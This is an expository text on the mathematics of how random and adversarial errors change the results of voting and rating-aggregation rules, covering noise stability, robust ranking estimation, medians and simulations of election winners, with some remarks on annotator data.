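Ballots can sometimes be evidence against a shared truth. In the hundred-voter profile, 64 voters rank *a* last and 33 rank it first. If the ballots came from one Mallows model in which 64% put *a* last, only about 1% would put it first. Random error around a single ranking can't plausibly explain this split. But a third of the voters might have been misled about *a* in the same way, and their ballots would look exactly like those of people who really prefer it.

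## Proofs about how often random errors change the result

Errors in votes can change who wins even when people simply want different things and there is no shared truth for the votes to reveal. In *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games*, Kalai (2018) considers an election in which every voter picks one of two candidates at random and the count gets 1% of the votes wrong. In a single majority vote with a large electorate, the errors change the winner about 6% of the time. Under some other voting rules, they do so close to 50% of the time, about as often as if the winner were picked at random.

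### Noise stability and influence

The theorems usually assume that each vote has probability $\varepsilon$ of being replaced by one chosen uniformly at random. With two options, only half of the replaced votes change on average, so Kalai's 1% of wrong votes corresponds to $\varepsilon = 2\%$. The noise stability of a rule is the probability that these errors leave its result unchanged.

With two options and many voters who choose at random, a majority vote changes its result with probability

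$$\frac{\arccos(1-\varepsilon)}{\pi},$$

which is 4.5% for $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 14% for $\varepsilon = 10\%$.

A voter's influence is the probability that reversing that one vote changes the result when everyone else votes at random. Heilman (2021), in *Designing Stable Elections*, puts each voter's influence under majority rule at about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, where $n$ is the number of voters. That is about 8% for 101 voters and 1 in 12,500 for 100 million.

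Under a dictatorship, one voter has an influence of 1 and the others have none. The result changes only if the dictator's own vote flips, which happens 0.5% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1\%$, a ninth of the rate for majority. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that no balanced rule, meaning one that gives each option the same chance of winning, is more stable than a dictatorship. A rule that ignores the votes never changes its result, and a rule that always elects the less popular option is exactly as stable as majority. High noise stability therefore doesn't show that a rule is good. It is informative only for comparing balanced rules that give no voter much influence.

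### Why the damage grows like a square root

Suppose 10,000 people vote at random between two options. The margin then has a standard deviation of 100 votes. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, about 50 votes flip, and each flip moves the margin by 2. Most of these moves cancel, leaving a net shift with a standard deviation of about 14 votes. The result changes only if the shift goes against the winner and exceeds the original margin.

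The typical shift in the margin grows with the square root of the number of flips, and the chance that the original margin was small enough to be overturned is proportional to that shift. Quadrupling the error rate from 1% to 4% therefore doubles the share of changed results, from 4.5% to 9%. Similarly, cutting the share of changed results to a tenth requires cutting the error rate to a hundredth of its original level.

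Adding voters doesn't change the chance that errors alter the result, because the typical margin and the typical shift grow at the same rate. Both are ten times larger with a million voters than with ten thousand. In Condorcet's jury theorem, by contrast, more voters do help, because the correct option's expected lead grows faster than the random variation around it.

The exact formula comes from geometry. In a large electorate, the original and corrupted margins behave like two normal variables with correlation $1-\varepsilon$. They can be pictured as the projections of a randomly pointing arrow onto two lines that pass through its base and meet at an angle $\theta$, where $\cos\theta = 1-\varepsilon$. The errors change the result when the projections have opposite signs, which happens when the arrow points into either of two wedges of angle $\theta$. Those wedges make up $2\theta$ of the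 full circle of $2\pi$, so the probability of a changed result is $\theta/\pi$.

### Majority is Stablest

Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2010), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved that no rule of the restricted kind does noticeably better than majority. Choose any error rate $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and any tolerance $\eta > 0$. Their Majority is Stablest theorem guarantees that there is a threshold $\tau > 0$ such that every balanced rule in which no voter's influence exceeds $\tau$ satisfies

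$$P(\text{result changes}) \ge \frac{\arccos(1-\varepsilon)}{\pi} - \eta.$$

The proof first replaces the $+1$ or $-1$ votes with normally distributed (Gaussian) numbers. The invariance principle, a generalisation of the central limit theorem, shows that this barely affects the rule's stability as long as no single voter has much influence. Each profile is now a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the rule divides the space into a region where one option wins and a region where the other does. Errors move the point at random, and the result changes if the point crosses the boundary.

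Christer Borell had already proved, in a result known as Borell's inequality, that among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, random moves cross the boundary of a half-space least often. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and it is the region that most often contains both the original point and the corrupted one. For a balanced rule, the flat boundary passes through the centre. In terms of votes, a half-space that treats all voters alike is then the majority rule, which checks whether the sum of the votes is positive.

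A half-space tilted towards some voters corresponds to a weighted majority, which is just as stable if no weight dominates. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) shows that only rules close to weighted majorities come near the bound.

The theorem says little about small groups, because $\eta$ shrinks very slowly as influences fall. In a version that Heilman states, the tolerance is a constant times

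$$\frac{\log\log(1/\tau)}{\log(1/\tau)}.$$

For a majority vote among 100 million people, this fraction is still about 24%, several times larger than the 4.5% at stake. The theorem describes behavior in the limit and gives no useful guarantee for a panel of a hundred annotators.

### Majorities of majorities

Many institutions take a majority within each group and then a majority of the groups. Heilman compares a single national majority with a two-level system of 51 equal states, a simplified version of the US Electoral College. When errors are very rare, they change the two-level result about 5.7 times as often as the single-majority result. This ratio is smaller when several states are likely to change at once. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, each large state's result has a 4.5% chance of changing, and the national result changes about 13% of the time, nearly three times as often as under a single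 majority.

Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, shows why two levels of majority voting are worse than one. The group results have an error rate of the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. These results are the votes in the second majority, so the square root is taken again, and with many large groups the chance of a changed result grows like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

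Small groups enlarge errors more slowly, but a tall tree of them has the same effect. Suppose voters form groups of three, the winners in three groups form a new group of three, and so on up to a single result. Let $q$ be the probability that an entry at one level has changed. If $q$ is small, the chance that one of three entries has changed is about $3q$, and that entry decides the group's result half the time, when the other two disagree. Each level therefore multiplies the error by about 1.5. The exact rule is

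$$q_{\text{next}} = \tfrac32 q - \tfrac32 q^2 + q^3.$$

Starting from $\varepsilon = 1\%$, so that $q = 0.5\%$ for individual votes, the tree behaves as follows:

| Levels | Voters | Results that change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 243 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 18% |
| 15 | 14.3 million | 39% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 47% |

A single majority vote among the same people never exceeds 4.5%.

With 243 voters, however, the tree is slightly more stable than a single majority, which changes 3.9% of the time. At that size only one or two votes are flipped, so stability depends on how likely a single vote is to be decisive. *Strong noise sensitivity and random graphs* (2013) notes that a voter's influence in a tree with $k$ levels is $2^{-k}$. With five levels that is 1 in 32, compared with about 1 in 20 under a single majority. The tree is less stable only when there are enough errors to reach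 many of its branches.

Kalai (2005), in *Noise Sensitivity and Chaos in Social Choice Theory*, identified a class of rules that behave like the tall tree, including natural multi-level majority rules. Under these rules, for any fixed error rate above zero, the correlation between the results with and without errors tends to zero as the electorate grows. Measuring preferences more accurately only means that it takes a larger electorate to weaken the correlation as much. In the tree of threes, reducing the error rate a hundredfold allows about eleven more levels before errors change the result as often as they did before.

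Kalai calls such rules chaotic because, when voters rank the options at random, every possible set of pairwise results becomes equally likely. With three options there are eight such sets, and two of them are cycles, so a chaotic rule produces a cycle 25% of the time. Mossel calculates that direct majority votes on each pair produce one only 8.8% of the time.

Rounding at each level causes the damage. A group that splits 2 to 1 passes the same answer to the next level as a unanimous group, so the information about which votes were close is lost. If every group passed on its vote count instead of its winner, the final result would be the same as under a single majority vote, however many levels there were. A developer who keeps only the majority label from each team of annotators, and then takes a majority across teams, adds a level of rounding that keeping the counts would avoid.

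### Three or more options

In 2004, Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell proposed the Plurality is Stablest conjecture, which extends the result for majority to more than two options. Under the conjecture, if each voter names one option at random, no balanced rule that gives each voter only a small influence is noticeably more stable than plurality.

With three options and $\rho = 1-\varepsilon$, plurality in a large electorate changes its result with probability

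$$\frac23 - \frac{3}{4\pi^2}\Bigl(\arccos(-\rho)^2 - \arccos(\rho/2)^2\Bigr),$$

which is 6.7% at $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 21% at 10%. The rise from 4.5% to 6.7% also has a geometric explanation. The vote totals of three options can be drawn as a point in a plane, which plurality divides into three sectors of 120 degrees. Their borders are three half-lines, one and a half times as much border as the single straight line that separates two options.

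Plurality ignores everything below first place. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, looked for a version of the conjecture that would favour a rule using whole rankings, and added the condition that the rule must never elect a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every rival head to head. Plurality fails this condition because it elects the Condorcet loser, *a*, in the hundred-voter profile. Heilman conjectures that Borda is the most stable of the balanced, low-influence rules that meet the condition.

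The Borda conjecture follows from the plurality conjecture. In a large electorate of random voters, Borda scores also behave like a Gaussian point in a plane divided into three 120-degree sectors. Replacing a share $\varepsilon$ of ballots with random rankings reduces the correlation between the original and noisy scores to $1-\varepsilon$, as it does for plurality. The two rules therefore have the same noise stability in the limit, so if no rule is more stable than plurality, the same is true of Borda. Borda also never elects a Condorcet loser.

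Whether plurality and Borda are equally stable depends on the kind of error. Suppose that 1% of ballots instead have two neighbouring places swapped, with either pair of neighbours equally likely. Half of these swaps change the first place, the only one plurality counts, while every swap moves a single Borda point from one option to another. The correlation is then 0.9925 for plurality and 0.995 for Borda, so the result changes 5.8% of the time under plurality and 4.7% under Borda. If people mostly confuse options that they rank next to each other, as the Mallows model assumes, Borda is more stable.

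Heilman also simulated elections with random rankings of three options and replaced some of the ballots with new random ones. The table gives the estimated probability that the winner changes.

| Rule | 1% replaced | 5% replaced | 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | .066 | .149 | .209 |
| Borda | .066 | .150 | .214 |
| Kemeny | .071 | .154 | .215 |
| Instant runoff | .078 | .162 | .225 |
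| Copeland | .117 | .188 | .243 |

The plurality row matches the formula to within about 0.001. Heilman had expected instant runoff to be the most stable rule that avoids electing Condorcet losers, and suggests in hindsight that rules with more conditions give errors more chances to change the outcome. With four options and 1% of ballots replaced, the rules fall in the same order, and the figures range from 0.078 for plurality to 0.159 for Copeland.

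Copeland's high figure may come more from ties than from errors. In the 8.8% of elections with a majority cycle, Copeland has a three-way tie. If the simulation broke each tie with a fresh random draw, the winner would change in two thirds of these cases, or 5.9% of all elections, even without any errors. That would account for half of the .117 and explain why Copeland's figure roughly doubles between 1% and 10% corruption while plurality's triples. If so, a fixed tie-breaking order would remove much of Copeland's disadvantage. Simulations that start from more structured elections, rather than random ballots, rank the rules differently.

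Neither conjecture is fully settled. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (Heilman, August 2026) proved the plurality conjecture for three options when the correlation between original and corrupted votes is at most 0.4. This implies the Borda conjecture for positive correlations up to 0.4. But at a correlation of 0.4, random votes have replaced 60% of the real ones, and plurality changes its result 51% of the time. Mathematicians have also solved the limiting case in which errors become vanishingly rare, where the problem resembles finding the shape of joined soap bubbles. The conjectures remain open between these two cases, which is the range that matters most for real surveys.

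The conjectures remain largely unproven for four or more options. Heilman repeats this assessment in *On the Propeller Conjecture* (October 2026), which simplifies OpenAI's proof of a related conjecture about dividing space. That conjecture allows the parts to differ in size, and Heilman considers the version that requires equally large parts out of reach of current methods. Heilman also has no guess about which rule is most stable among those that, like Copeland and Kemeny, must elect any option that beats every rival.

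### When one option has a clear lead

All these results assume that voters are evenly split and vote independently. Kalai calls this assumption far from realistic, and Feys (2015) objects in *Fourier Analysis for Social Choice* that it leaves out correlation between people's votes.

Random errors change the result much less often when one option has a lead. Suppose each of 10,000 voters independently prefers option A with probability 51%, and random votes replace 1% of the real ones. The expected margin is 200 votes, twice its standard deviation, so the margin is rarely small enough for errors to overturn. The result changes about 0.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% when voters are equally likely to prefer either option. If the probability of preferring A is 52%, the result changes about once in 60,000 elections.

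If A's expected share of the vote exceeds B's by $d$, the chance of a changed result is roughly that for an evenly split group multiplied by $e^{-nd^2/2}$, as long as errors are rare and the lead is modest. The same lead therefore reduces the risk more in a larger group. In a group of 100, a 51–49 lean reduces the risk by only 2%, and a 60–40 lean reduces it to about an eighth. The evenly split model is a reasonable guide to any close question for a small panel, but only to near ties for a survey of many thousands.

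Kalai's chaos also disappears when one option leads. In the tree of threes, if a share $p$ of the entries at one level favour A, then on average a share $3p^2 - 2p^3$ do at the next. *Sociophysics* (2008), a review of models of group opinion, uses this recursion to study hierarchies. A share of 55% becomes 57% after one level, 83% after five and 99.9% after eight. Replacing 1% of the votes at the bottom barely changes the 99.9%.

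The tree is still less likely than a single majority vote to choose the favoured option. With 243 voters who each favour A with probability 55%, A wins 83% of the time in the tree and 94% under a single majority. Replacing 10% of the votes with coin flips lowers these figures to 80% and 92%. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) proves that a direct majority is more likely than a layered one to choose the favoured option whatever the size of its lead, although the difference vanishes when the lead is very small or very large.

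Heilman, Mossel and Neeman showed in 2016 that Plurality is Stablest, the conjecture for three or more options, is false when the options have unequal chances of winning. With two options, Majority is Stablest does have a version for unequal chances, in which the most stable rule is a majority with a shifted threshold.

Models of independent errors can miss ways in which real elections are fragile. According to Heilman, changing 59,301 votes in Ohio would have reversed the US presidential election of 2004, although the winner led by about 3 million votes nationally. Random errors would almost never do this, because they would have to fall in one state and nearly all favour the same candidate. But a systematic error in that state could reverse the result, as could someone choosing which votes to alter.

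## Worst-case guarantees against a limited number of errors

The noise-stability results average over elections in which everyone votes at random, so they give little weight to finely balanced profiles or to errors that fall where they do the most damage, as they could have in Ohio in 2004. Worst-case guarantees cover these cases by limiting how badly a rule can perform when the profile, the errors or both are as unfavourable as possible.

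### One random swap in an unfavourable profile

*On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments* (Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, 2007) considers random errors in the worst-case profile, where a profile is the full set of ballots. Each error swaps two neighbouring options on one ballot. With $n$ voters and $m$ options, there are $n(m-1)$ possible swaps, all equally likely. The 1-robustness of a rule is the lowest probability, over all profiles, that one swap leaves the winner unchanged. The $k$-robustness is the same minimum for $k$ independent swaps made one after another.

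No rule with more than one possible winner has a 1-robustness of 1. A series of swaps between neighbouring alternatives can turn any profile into any other, so if two profiles have different winners, at least one swap in the series must change the winner.

For rules that award points by position, the size of the risk depends on how often the points drop from one place on the ballot to the next. Call this number $a$. Plurality's points drop only once, after first place, while Borda's drop at every step, so that $a = m-1$. A swap between two places worth the same number of points changes nobody's score, which leaves at most $a$ dangerous swaps out of $m-1$ on each ballot. Therefore

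$$P(\text{winner unchanged}) \ge \frac{m-1-a}{m-1}.$$

For plurality this is $(m-2)/(m-1)$, or 75% with five options and 89% with ten. For Borda it is zero, so the argument gives no guarantee.

A tied profile shows that Borda's worst case is poor. Suppose three voters rank the options *x, y, z*; *y, z, x*; and *z, x, y*. Each option has 3 Borda points, and *x* wins on a tie-break. Of the six possible swaps of adjacent options, the two that promote *x* keep it the winner, and the other four raise *y* or *z* to 4 points and make that option the winner. Plurality also ties here, but *x* survives four of the six swaps, because three happen below first place and one promotes *x*. With $m$ options in the same cyclic pattern, the winner under a scoring rule survives a random swap with probability $(m-a)/m$, where $a$ is the number of pairs of adjacent positions with different scores. For Borda,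 $a = m-1$, so the probability is $1/m$.

For Copeland, the bad profile consists of pairs of voters with exactly opposite rankings, so every head-to-head contest is a tie and every option scores zero. Any swap breaks one tie and gives the promoted option the only positive score. The original winner still wins only if the swap promotes it. At most one of the $m-1$ swaps on each ballot does that, so Copeland's 1-robustness is at most $1/(m-1)$.

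The table gives the bounds for ten options. Veto gives a point to every option except the one a voter ranks last. Bucklin counts first places, then first and second places, and so on until some option has been counted on more than half the ballots. Maximin elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is best.

| Rule | 1-robustness is at least | 1-robustness is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | 0.89 | 0.90 |
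| Bucklin | 0.89 | just under 1 |
| Plurality with a runoff between the top two | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Copeland, maximin | 0 | 0.11 |
| Borda | 0 | 0.10 |

If a rule survives one swap with probability at least $\rho$ in every profile, it survives $k$ swaps with probability at least $\rho^k$. For plurality with five options, this guarantee falls from 75% for one swap to 6% for ten.

### What a tie can show

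The low figures for Borda and Copeland come from exact ties, where changing the winner does little harm. In the three-voter example, the ballots did not favour *a* over *b* or *c*, so by Borda's standard the new winner is as good as the old one.

The rules look quite different away from ties. In the hundred-voter profile from Procaccia and Singh's lecture notes, none of the 400 possible neighbouring swaps changes the winner under plurality, Borda or instant runoff. Under Copeland, any one of 40 swaps reduces *c*'s majority over *b* from 51–49 to 50–50, which leaves the two tied for first place.

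Judging the rules by averages can even reverse their order. For example, when three options are ranked at random, swapping neighbouring options changes the winner less often under Borda than under plurality. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) prove in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that Borda is robust to random errors in predicting people's votes.

Plurality's high figure is partly a result of ignoring most of the ballot, and a dictatorship's would be higher still.

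The tied profiles show that no one can guarantee, before seeing the ballots, that a Borda or Copeland winner will stay the same after even one small error. Such a guarantee requires knowing the winner's margin.

### Errors that fall where they do most damage

Suppose that an error can turn a ballot into any other ballot, and that errors occur where they do the most damage. With two options, each altered vote changes the margin by 2. A 60–40 majority among 100 voters therefore survives any nine altered votes, but ten can produce a tie.

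In the hundred-voter profile, rewriting a single ballot can change the Borda winner. If one of the 33 voters who rank the options *a, b, c, d, e* is recorded with *c* first and *b* last, *c* beats *b* by 246 points to 244. Under Copeland and Kemeny, it takes two rewritten ballots for *b* to win outright. Changing the winner takes three under instant runoff and six under plurality, where *a* leads by 11 first places. These numbers depend on the margins in this profile as well as on the rules.

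With many voters, it makes more sense to limit the share of corrupted ballots than their number. In *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, Liu and Moitra (2021) study how to recover the central ranking of a Mallows model from ballots drawn from it. Before the ballots are counted, an adversary inspects all of them and replaces up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ with arbitrary rankings. The same bounds hold whether the replacements are data-entry mistakes, nonsense answers or coordinated lies.

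If the genuine ballots agree well enough, ordinary majorities can do this. Replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ballots reduces the correct order's lead on any pair, which was at least $(1-\phi)/(1+\phi)$ of all ballots, by at most $2\varepsilon$. Given enough ballots, every pairwise-majority consistent rule therefore returns the true ranking if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\phi}{2(1+\phi)}.$$

At $\phi = 0.5$ this allows the adversary to replace nearly 17% of ballots. At $\phi = 0.9$ the limit is 2.6%, and at $\phi = 0.99$ it is 0.25%.

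Above the limit, Kemeny's rule can produce an error that grows with the number of options. Suppose the options are numbered by their true rank, $\phi = 0.99$, and the adversary replaces a random 1% of ballots with the ranking 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on. The correct order of two neighbours leads by only half a percentage point, so these ballots reverse the majority on every swapped pair. With enough voters, Kemeny's rule returns the adversary's ranking.

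Liu and Moitra measure the error by squaring how many places each option is out of position, adding the squares and taking the square root. Here each of the $m$ options is one place out, so the error is $\sqrt{m}$, which is 10 with 100 options and 100 with 10,000.

Kemeny's rule is the maximum likelihood estimate for this model, and Liu and Moitra point out that a single outlying observation can usually corrupt such estimates badly. Maximum likelihood estimation assumes that every observation came from the model, so it does not discard those that clearly did not. With rankings, one ballot adds only one vote to each pairwise comparison, so it can tip only close majorities, but it can tip many of them at once.

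Borda has a different weakness, which grows with the number of options. If the adversary moves the best option to last place on 1% of ballots, that option's average position falls by about one place when there are 100 options and by about 100 places when there are 10,000.

Liu and Moitra's estimator also begins with average positions, but it checks the spread of the ballots before using the average. It represents each ballot as a list of numbers giving the position of every option. Under a Mallows model, there is a limit to how much these lists can vary in any direction. If they exceed that limit in some direction, corrupted ballots must be responsible, and the algorithm removes ballots that lie far from the average in that direction.

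The normal amount of variation depends on the central ranking, which is also unknown, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the two. A rough estimate of the ranking gives a better estimate of the normal variation, which allows better filtering and then a better ranking.

For $\varepsilon$ below 0.1 and enough ballots, the estimated ranking is very likely to have an error of at most a constant times

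$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\phi}.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of options. Halving the share of corrupted ballots roughly halves the possible error, so accuracy falls gradually even though an adversary chooses the errors.

No other method can improve on this guarantee by more than the logarithmic factor. Liu and Moitra show that two Mallows models with central rankings about $\varepsilon/(1-\phi)$ apart produce ballots so similar that altering a fraction of order $\varepsilon$ of them can make one model look like the other.

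The method needs on the order of $(m/\varepsilon)^2$ ballots, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 160,000 for 20 options and $\varepsilon = 5\%$. It also assumes a shared truth, so if 5% of a population sincerely hold an unusual set of values, the filter may remove their ballots as outliers, just as it would corrupted ones. The guarantee does not cover a bias that affects most annotators, such as a preference for long answers, because such a bias alters far more than a tenth of the ballots.

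### Ballots as copies of one message

A receiver can correct errors in a message sent over a noisy line by comparing several copies of it. Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2016), in *Voting rules as error-correcting codes*, treat ballots as noisy copies of a true ranking. Instead of the Mallows model, they assume only that the ballots are, on average, at most $t$ swaps away from that ranking. One ballot can be completely wrong if the others are accurate enough to keep the average within $t$.

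If the true ranking's average distance from the ballots is at most $t$, any ranking that meets this bound could be the true one. The rule finds all such rankings and returns the ranking whose maximum distance from any of them is smallest.

Suppose two voters report *a, b, c* and three others report *a, c, b*; *b, a, c*; and *c, a, b*. The average distances of the six possible rankings from these ballots are:

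| Ranking | Average distance in swaps |
|---|---|
| *a, b, c* | 0.8 |
| *a, c, b* | 1.0 |
| *b, a, c* | 1.4 |
| *c, a, b* | 1.6 |
| *b, c, a* | 2.0 |
| *c, b, a* | 2.2 |

If $t = 1.5$, the top three rows are the candidates. The rule returns *a, b, c*, which is at most one swap from each.

The error of the result is never more than $2t$. To see why, take two candidates $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ and any ballot $v$. Going from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ by way of $v$ can't be shorter than going directly, so

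$$d(\sigma,\sigma') \le d(\sigma,v) + d(v,\sigma').$$

Each term on the right averages at most $t$ over all ballots, so any two candidates are at most $2t$ apart. The truth is one of the candidates, so returning any of them gives an error of at most $2t$.

Kemeny's ranking is always among the candidates, because no ranking is closer to the ballots on average. It therefore has the same guarantee, even if nobody knows $t$. Returning the ballot that is closest on average to the others is quicker and guarantees an error of at most $3t$.

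These guarantees hold for any number of voters, but adding voters doesn't improve them. If half of the ballots rank the alternatives *a, b, c, d* and the other half rank them *b, a, c, d*, each ranking is an average of half a swap from the ballots, and no rule can identify the true one. Procaccia and colleagues use larger examples of the same kind to show that, over a wide range of $t$, no rule can guarantee much less than $2t$.

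A guarantee that allows the result to be twice as wrong as the average voter is not very reassuring. Benadè (2019) presents joint work with Anson Kahng and Ariel Procaccia in *Equity and efficiency in computational social choice* that uses a less cautious objective. Their rule returns the ranking with the smallest average distance, instead of the smallest maximum distance, from the candidates for the true ranking. This average is at most $t$ because the average distance between ballots and candidates is at most $t$, so at least one ballot must do as well as that, and the rule can always return that ballot. However, the guarantee treats all the candidates as equally likely, and the true ranking may be further away than the average.

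The change matters more when the aim is to pick a single winner. Even if all voters submit the same ranking, the top option could be about $t$ places lower in the true ranking, so no choice can guarantee a better position. Benadè's bound on the position of the best choice, averaged over the candidates, grows only with $\sqrt{t}$.

That result depends on how one counts errors. If a single error can swap any two options on a ballot, it can move the best option to the bottom. There are then profiles with small $t$ in which every option has an average position of at least the order of $\sqrt{m}$.

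Benadè compared the average-error and maximum-error methods on 6,367 votes from online workers, who ranked either four pictures by number of dots or four puzzle positions by the number of moves needed to solve them. The correct rankings were known. Both methods need an estimate of $t$. If it is too low, the true ranking may not be among the candidates, so it is safer to guess high. With high guesses, the average-error method usually came closer to the truth because it gave less weight to far-fetched candidates. For complete rankings scored by swap distance, the two methods performed almost identically.

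The same kind of argument also applies when people really disagree and the target is the profile of their true ballots. If recording errors alter the ballots by an average of $t$ swaps each, they change any ranking's average number of disagreements with the ballots by at most $t$. Kemeny's ranking of the recorded ballots therefore has at most $2t$ more disagreements per voter with the true ballots than the best possible ranking has.

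In the hundred-voter profile, for example, two mistaken ballots made *b* the Kemeny winner instead of *c*, but the resulting ranking had only two more disagreements with the true ballots than the best ranking, so it was almost as good a compromise. Whether that counts as fragile depends on whether the developer needs the correct winner or only a ranking that people find about as acceptable.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median

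Suppose nine annotators rate a response for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, and their ratings are 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12. The mean and the median are both 7. So is the trimmed mean, which here averages the ratings without the highest and lowest. Then someone enters the 6 as 60, and later enters the 5 as 50.

| | Correct ratings | 6 entered as 60 | 5 also entered as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
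| Mean | 7 | 13 | 18 |
| Trimmed mean | 7 | 7.9 | 14.3 |
| Median | 7 | 8 | 9 |

One mistaken rating of 60 nearly doubles the mean. The trimmed mean discards that rating but does not protect against a second bad one. Each bad rating moves the median only to the next rating in order.

Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data an adversary must replace to push the result as far as they like. With nine ratings, the breakdown point is 1/9 for the mean, 2/9 for this trimmed mean and 5/9 for the median. As the sample grows, the mean's breakdown point approaches zero, the median's approaches one half, and a trimmed mean's approaches the share removed from each end.

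The breakdown point assumes that ratings can be arbitrarily large. On a scale from 0 to 100, changing one rating out of nine shifts the mean by at most about 11 points, and changing one out of a thousand shifts it by at most 0.1. Corrupting 1% of the ratings moves the mean by no more than one point, however the adversary chooses them.

The median has no such limit when opinion is split. Suppose four annotators rate a joke's harmfulness at 10 and five rate it at 90. If an error changes one of the 90s to a 10, the median drops from 90 to 10, while the mean falls only from 54 to 46. On a bounded scale with a divided population, the mean therefore loses accuracy gradually, while a single error can reverse the median's result.

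*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) looks for rules that avoid both problems. It considers platforms where people rate only a few of a huge number of items, so an item may have only one rating, which may be dishonest. Trimming can't help in that case, and the median is that one rating. The paper requires that removing any one voter change an item's score by at most a chosen amount $L$, whatever the other ratings are. Without a limit on the size of ratings, neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement.

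Their regularised median does. It is the value of $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_i |z - \theta_i|,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the ratings. The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The extra term pulls the score towards zero, which serves as the default. When $z$ does not coincide with a rating, the minimum satisfies

$$z = L \times (\text{number of ratings above } z - \text{number below } z).$$

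Each rating's effect depends only on whether it is above or below $z$, so a rating of 9,000 has no more influence than a rating of 90. With $L = 2$, the nine harmfulness ratings give a score of 6. The score stays at 6 after the first data-entry mistake and rises to 7 after the second. A response whose only rating is 90 gets a score of 2.

Allouah and colleagues' second rule combines bounded influence with the mean. It moves any rating outside an allowed range around the regularised median to the edge of that range, then averages the ratings. The range widens as more people rate the item. If all ratings lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, the rule gives exactly the ordinary mean once there are at least $8\Delta/L$ ratings. For ratings between $-50$ and 50 and $L = 2$, that takes 200 raters.

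A rule that limits the effect of a mistaken extreme rating also limits the effect of an intentional one, and this matters more when there are fewer raters. If the 60 in the table came from an annotator who recognised a coded insult that the other eight had missed, the mean of 13 would at least reflect the warning, while the median of 8 would hardly differ from that of a harmless text. The regularised median would reduce the effect of the warning even more if that annotator were the only one to see the response.

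Strong preferences can also decide which option does the most good overall. Suppose five people rate a policy at $-1$ and four at $+50$. The mean is about 22 and the median is $-1$, so using the median would rate the policy as slightly harmful even though the gains far exceed the losses. Raising the four ratings to 500 would not change the median. When a typing mistake and a sincere conviction produce the same number, no formula applied to a single set of ratings can tell them apart, but checking an extreme rating with the person who gave it can.

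## Errors added to known votes: simulations and predicted ballots

With real ballots, researchers rarely know which votes are wrong, so they can't see how the errors affected the result. They can instead start with ballots they treat as correct, add errors, and compare the results before and after. Two groups have done this by replacing each person's ranking with a draw from a Mallows model centred on that ranking, so people keep their real disagreements and each ballot gets its own random mistakes. One group wanted to know how secure election winners are, and the other wanted to use machine predictions to vote on people's behalf. They reached opposite conclusions about Copeland's rule.

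### How much noise a winner survives

*A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) simulated elections with 100 voters and 10 options. The voters' true rankings also came from a Mallows model, this time centered on one ranking shared by all voters, with 16 levels of disagreement ranging from identical rankings to completely random ones. For each level, the study generated 500 elections, added errors to every ballot, and counted how often the original winner still won.

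The 50%-winner threshold is the lowest error level at which the original winner wins less than half the time. Error levels run from 0 (no errors) to 1 (completely random ballots). With ten options and an error level of 0.4, errors reverse an average of 9 of the 45 pairs on each ballot, or 20%.

Copeland and Borda had the highest thresholds, followed by Bucklin, instant runoff and then plurality. The gap was widest when the true rankings were random. In that case, the average threshold was about 0.4 for the first three rules and 0.2 for the other two, so the plurality or instant runoff winner typically changed once errors reversed about 10% of pairs.

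An example shows why plurality did badly. Suppose 50 voters rank *x* first and *y* second, while 49 rank *y* first and *x* last. Option *x* wins by one vote, but swapping the top two options on any of the 50 ballots makes *y* the winner. Option *x* can gain a first place only by moving from last to first on one of the other 49. Boehmer and colleagues describe options like *y* as hidden contenders. Rules that use the whole ballot also count the second places that make such options strong.

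The ranking of the voting rules changed when the researchers reversed half of the true rankings, which splits the voters into two opposed camps. Suppose 52 voters rank options 1 to 10 in order and 48 rank them in reverse. Option 1 wins under Copeland, but if three of the 52 swap options 1 and 2, option 2 beats every rival. Option 1 still wins under instant runoff, because the three ballots transfer to it once option 2 is eliminated. Its main rival under that rule is option 10, which has to pass it on ballots where nine swaps separate them.

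The researchers consider this fragility an advantage of Copeland, Borda and Bucklin. They argue that the winner should not be too secure when two camps are almost the same size. The change also does little harm in this example, since options 1 and 2 are ranked next to each other on every ballot.

### Narrow wins in real contests

Boehmer and colleagues also added errors to the results of 38 Formula 1 seasons. They treated each race as a ballot that ranks the drivers and used the points system of the time. The 2007 champion finished one point ahead of two rivals. That champion loses the title 22% of the time when an average of five random swaps between drivers in adjacent places are spread over the season. A single random swap is enough in 5.6% of cases, because one place near the top can be worth two points.

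Random swaps can hurt a leader more often than they help. The 1994 champion, who also won by a point, came first in eight races and second in two, and scored nothing in the other six. Ten of the twelve possible swaps involving this driver would lose the driver points and the title, because a driver in first place can only move down. Similarly, most mistakes about a very popular response in a preference dataset will lower its rank.

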